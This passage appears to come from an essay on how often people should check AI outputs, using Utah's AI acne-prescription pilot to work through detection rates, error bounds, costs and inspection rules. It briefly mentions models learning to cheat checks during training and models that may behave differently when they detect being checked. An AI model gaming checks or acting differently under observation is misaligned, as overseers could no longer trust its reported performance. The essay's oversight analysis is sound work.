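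An organisation can measure d directly by planting outputs it knows are wrong. If it plants 50 errors and reviewers catch 40, d is about 0.8, with a standard error of 6 percentage points. The planted errors should be realistic and rare, because under the low-prevalence effect, frequent errors could make reviewers seem more reliable than they are in normal work. In medicine, the organisation must also remove the planted errors before they reach a patient.

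A heavier workload is likely to lower d, the chance that a reviewer catches an error. Suppose that a reviewer has four hours and that d rises with checking time along Koopman's exponential search curve. If the reviewer catches 80 percent of errors in 60 outputs, at four minutes each, they would catch 55 percent in 120 outputs, at two minutes each.

| Outputs reviewed | Minutes each | Errors caught | Errors missed | Reviewed outputs still wrong |
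|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4 | 4.8 | 1.2 | 2.0% |
| 120 | 2 | 6.6 | 5.4 | 4.5% |

The faster reviewer catches more errors in total, which is better if the other 60 outputs would have gone out unchecked. But anyone who treats "reviewed" as a guarantee of quality faces more than twice the risk of an error.

Trust can have a similar effect. Tan and colleagues warn that seeing the AI's reasoning first can anchor a reviewer's judgement, and recommend asking for the reviewer's own view before showing that reasoning. This takes longer than approving a finished answer, so it suits outputs where a missed defect would cause a large loss.

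### What 100 or 500 clean cases can rule out

Nolla Health began its pilot in Utah on 5 October 2026. Its AI prescribes acne treatments to adults based on photographs of the face and a medical questionnaire. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that the AI can choose from eight creams and gels but cannot prescribe pills. For the first 100 patients, a physician reviews every prescription before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 400, the AI sends the prescription itself and a physician reviews it later.

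After that, physicians check only a sample. HealthDay reports that they check at least 10 percent of prescriptions once a month, while KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions* reports that they check a sample weekly.

Suppose the first 100 prescriptions contain no errors. If each has the same independent probability p of being wrong, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^100. That chance is 37 percent when p is 1 percent, so a clean run is quite likely even with an average of one error per 100 prescriptions. It falls to 5 percent when p is 3.0 percent, so the organisation can rule out error rates above 3.0 percent with 95 percent confidence. For n clean cases, this limit is approximately 3 / n.

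The limit is higher if reviewers miss some errors, because the run shows only that p × d is small. The table includes the 1,250 cases that physicians review in the Doctronic and Legion pilots.

| Clean cases | Limit if d = 1 | Limit if d = 0.8 | Limit if d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.9% |
| 500 | 0.60% | 0.75% | 1.2% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 0.30% | 0.48% |

Even if the physicians missed no errors, the next 1,000 prescriptions could contain 30 errors after 100 cases in which they found none, or six after 500 such cases.

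Whether that is good enough depends on the escape loss. Suppose a physician's check costs $5 and catches 80 percent of errors. If a wrong acne cream does $100 of harm, the break-even probability is 6.25 percent, and 100 clean cases are enough to justify no longer checking every case. The break-even probability falls to 0.31 percent for a wrong prescription that does $2,000 of harm, and 500 clean cases are not enough. Nolla's chief executive argues that the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. This is a reasonable argument for starting with acne, but it would not support the same schedule for a more dangerous drug.

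Nolla's chief medical advisor says in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that the company had also tested the AI on more than 10,000 cases before the pilot. If the AI made no errors in those cases, the tests could rule out error rates above 0.03 percent, but only for patients like those in the tests and only if someone had reliably checked the results. Patients in the pilot might take poorer photographs or leave out part of their medical history.

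A review after the prescription has gone out is also worth less than one beforehand, because it may stop a patient from continuing with the wrong treatment but cannot undo harm already done. For a later review, the formula for the value of a check should use only the part of L that the physician can still prevent.

### When to return to full checking

The limits in the table hold only if p stays the same. After a model update or a change in the patients the company treats, 500 earlier clean cases are weak evidence about the new p. Nolla's advisor hopes to offer the service from the age of 13, but a pilot limited to adults provides little evidence about teenagers.

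Tan and colleagues point out that AI errors, unlike the idiosyncratic mistakes of individual people, are correlated across cases. For example, one fault might cause the AI to overlook a particular medicine in every patient's history. If one patient in 500 takes that medicine, there is a 37 percent chance that none of the first 500 patients does, in which case the physicians will have no opportunity to notice the fault.

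When errors have a common cause, a single error is strong evidence that the cause is present. Suppose that 95 percent of updates leave the error rate at 0.1 percent, while 5 percent introduce a fault that raises it to 10 percent. Before any checks, the next prescription has a 0.6 percent chance of being wrong. If the first check finds an error, the probability of a fault rises from 5 to 84 percent, and the chance that the next prescription is wrong rises to 8.4 percent. If the first thirty checks find no errors, the probability of a fault falls to 0.2 percent.

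Thirty checks are enough here because the possible fault is large. To rule out a fault that affects 1 percent of prescriptions, the company would need about 300 checks that find no errors after each update. A company that updates its model every week may never complete that many between updates, so it should either check more or update less often.

As HealthDay describes it, each stage of the acne pilot only reduces checking, whereas Dodge's plan for conveyor belts restores full inspection after one defect. Suppose that physicians sampled 10 percent of prescriptions and, after finding an error, checked every prescription until 100 in a row were correct. By Dodge's formula, they would check about 15 percent of prescriptions if 0.5 percent were wrong, and about 95 percent if 5 percent were wrong. The rule would therefore add little checking while the AI was working well.

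When the AI makes an error, the company should also look for related cases. If the AI has overlooked a medicine once, the company can find every other patient who takes it and check their prescriptions first. Checking prescriptions at random would take much longer to reach these patients.

How often physicians check prescriptions matters, as well as how many they check. Suppose the AI issues 200 prescriptions a week, and a new fault makes 5 percent of them wrong. If physicians check 20 each week and miss no errors in those, they will find the first error after 1.6 weeks on average, by which time the AI will have issued about 16 wrong prescriptions. If they instead check 80 every four weeks, a fault that begins just after a review will cause about 40 wrong prescriptions before the next one. Companies can find faults sooner by also using other signals, such as complaints. Nolla must report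 adverse events to the state within 24 hours, according to Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*.

### How far the supplier game applies

In the supplier game, checking gives the supplier a reason to reduce defects. AI vendors can also influence p. Gray Swan's report notes that models often learn to cheat during training, when they receive rewards for passing a check without doing the task. A vendor can spend money on better training checks but, as in the game, its customers can't easily see whether it has.

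The mixed equilibrium, in which the buyer checks just often enough to keep the supplier indifferent, seems unlikely for most customers because it requires a supplier who responds to one buyer's rate of checking. An AI vendor usually trains a model once and sells it to many customers. If a customer accounts for a thousandth of the vendor's income, changing how often it checks will hardly affect the next model. The customer should therefore treat p as given and apply the break-even rule, while watching for updates. A very large customer or a regulator is more like the buyer in the game.

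If every customer reasons this way, vendors may have too little incentive to improve, because each customer ignores how its checks could benefit the others. Public tests can partly solve this problem by letting one organisation inspect on behalf of many. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, hopes that the tracker will start a "race to the top" on safety. This can work only if customers consider the results when they choose a model and vendors improve on more than the published tests.

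The game fits the Utah pilots better. The company that offers the service is the supplier, and the state is the inspector. The company benefits if its physicians agree with the AI, because high agreement leads to less review. Doctronic's own physicians reviewed its system, so the company could influence both the defects and the inspection. In the acne pilot, a physician chosen by the state's medical licensing board oversees the reviews. The state is also setting up a network of outside evaluators, according to FOX 13 News' *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*.

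A fixed schedule also gives a company that knows physicians will review the first 500 patients an incentive to take special care with them and spend less on quality later. After those 500, random samples are a better deterrent, as long as the company cannot predict which prescriptions physicians will check and loses something when they find an error. Random selection is also a sensible precaution in case a model behaves differently when it can detect that someone is checking its work.

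Liability can reduce the need for checks. In the simplified game, a supplier who paid for every defect, whether the buyer or a customer found it, chose high effort no matter how often the buyer checked. Utah's agreement with Legion partly does the same by leaving the company liable for harm to patients. But the incentive works only if patients notice the harm, trace it to the prescription and make a claim. Few people would do that over a mildly irritating acne cream, so liability gives Nolla less reason to prevent small errors than large ones.
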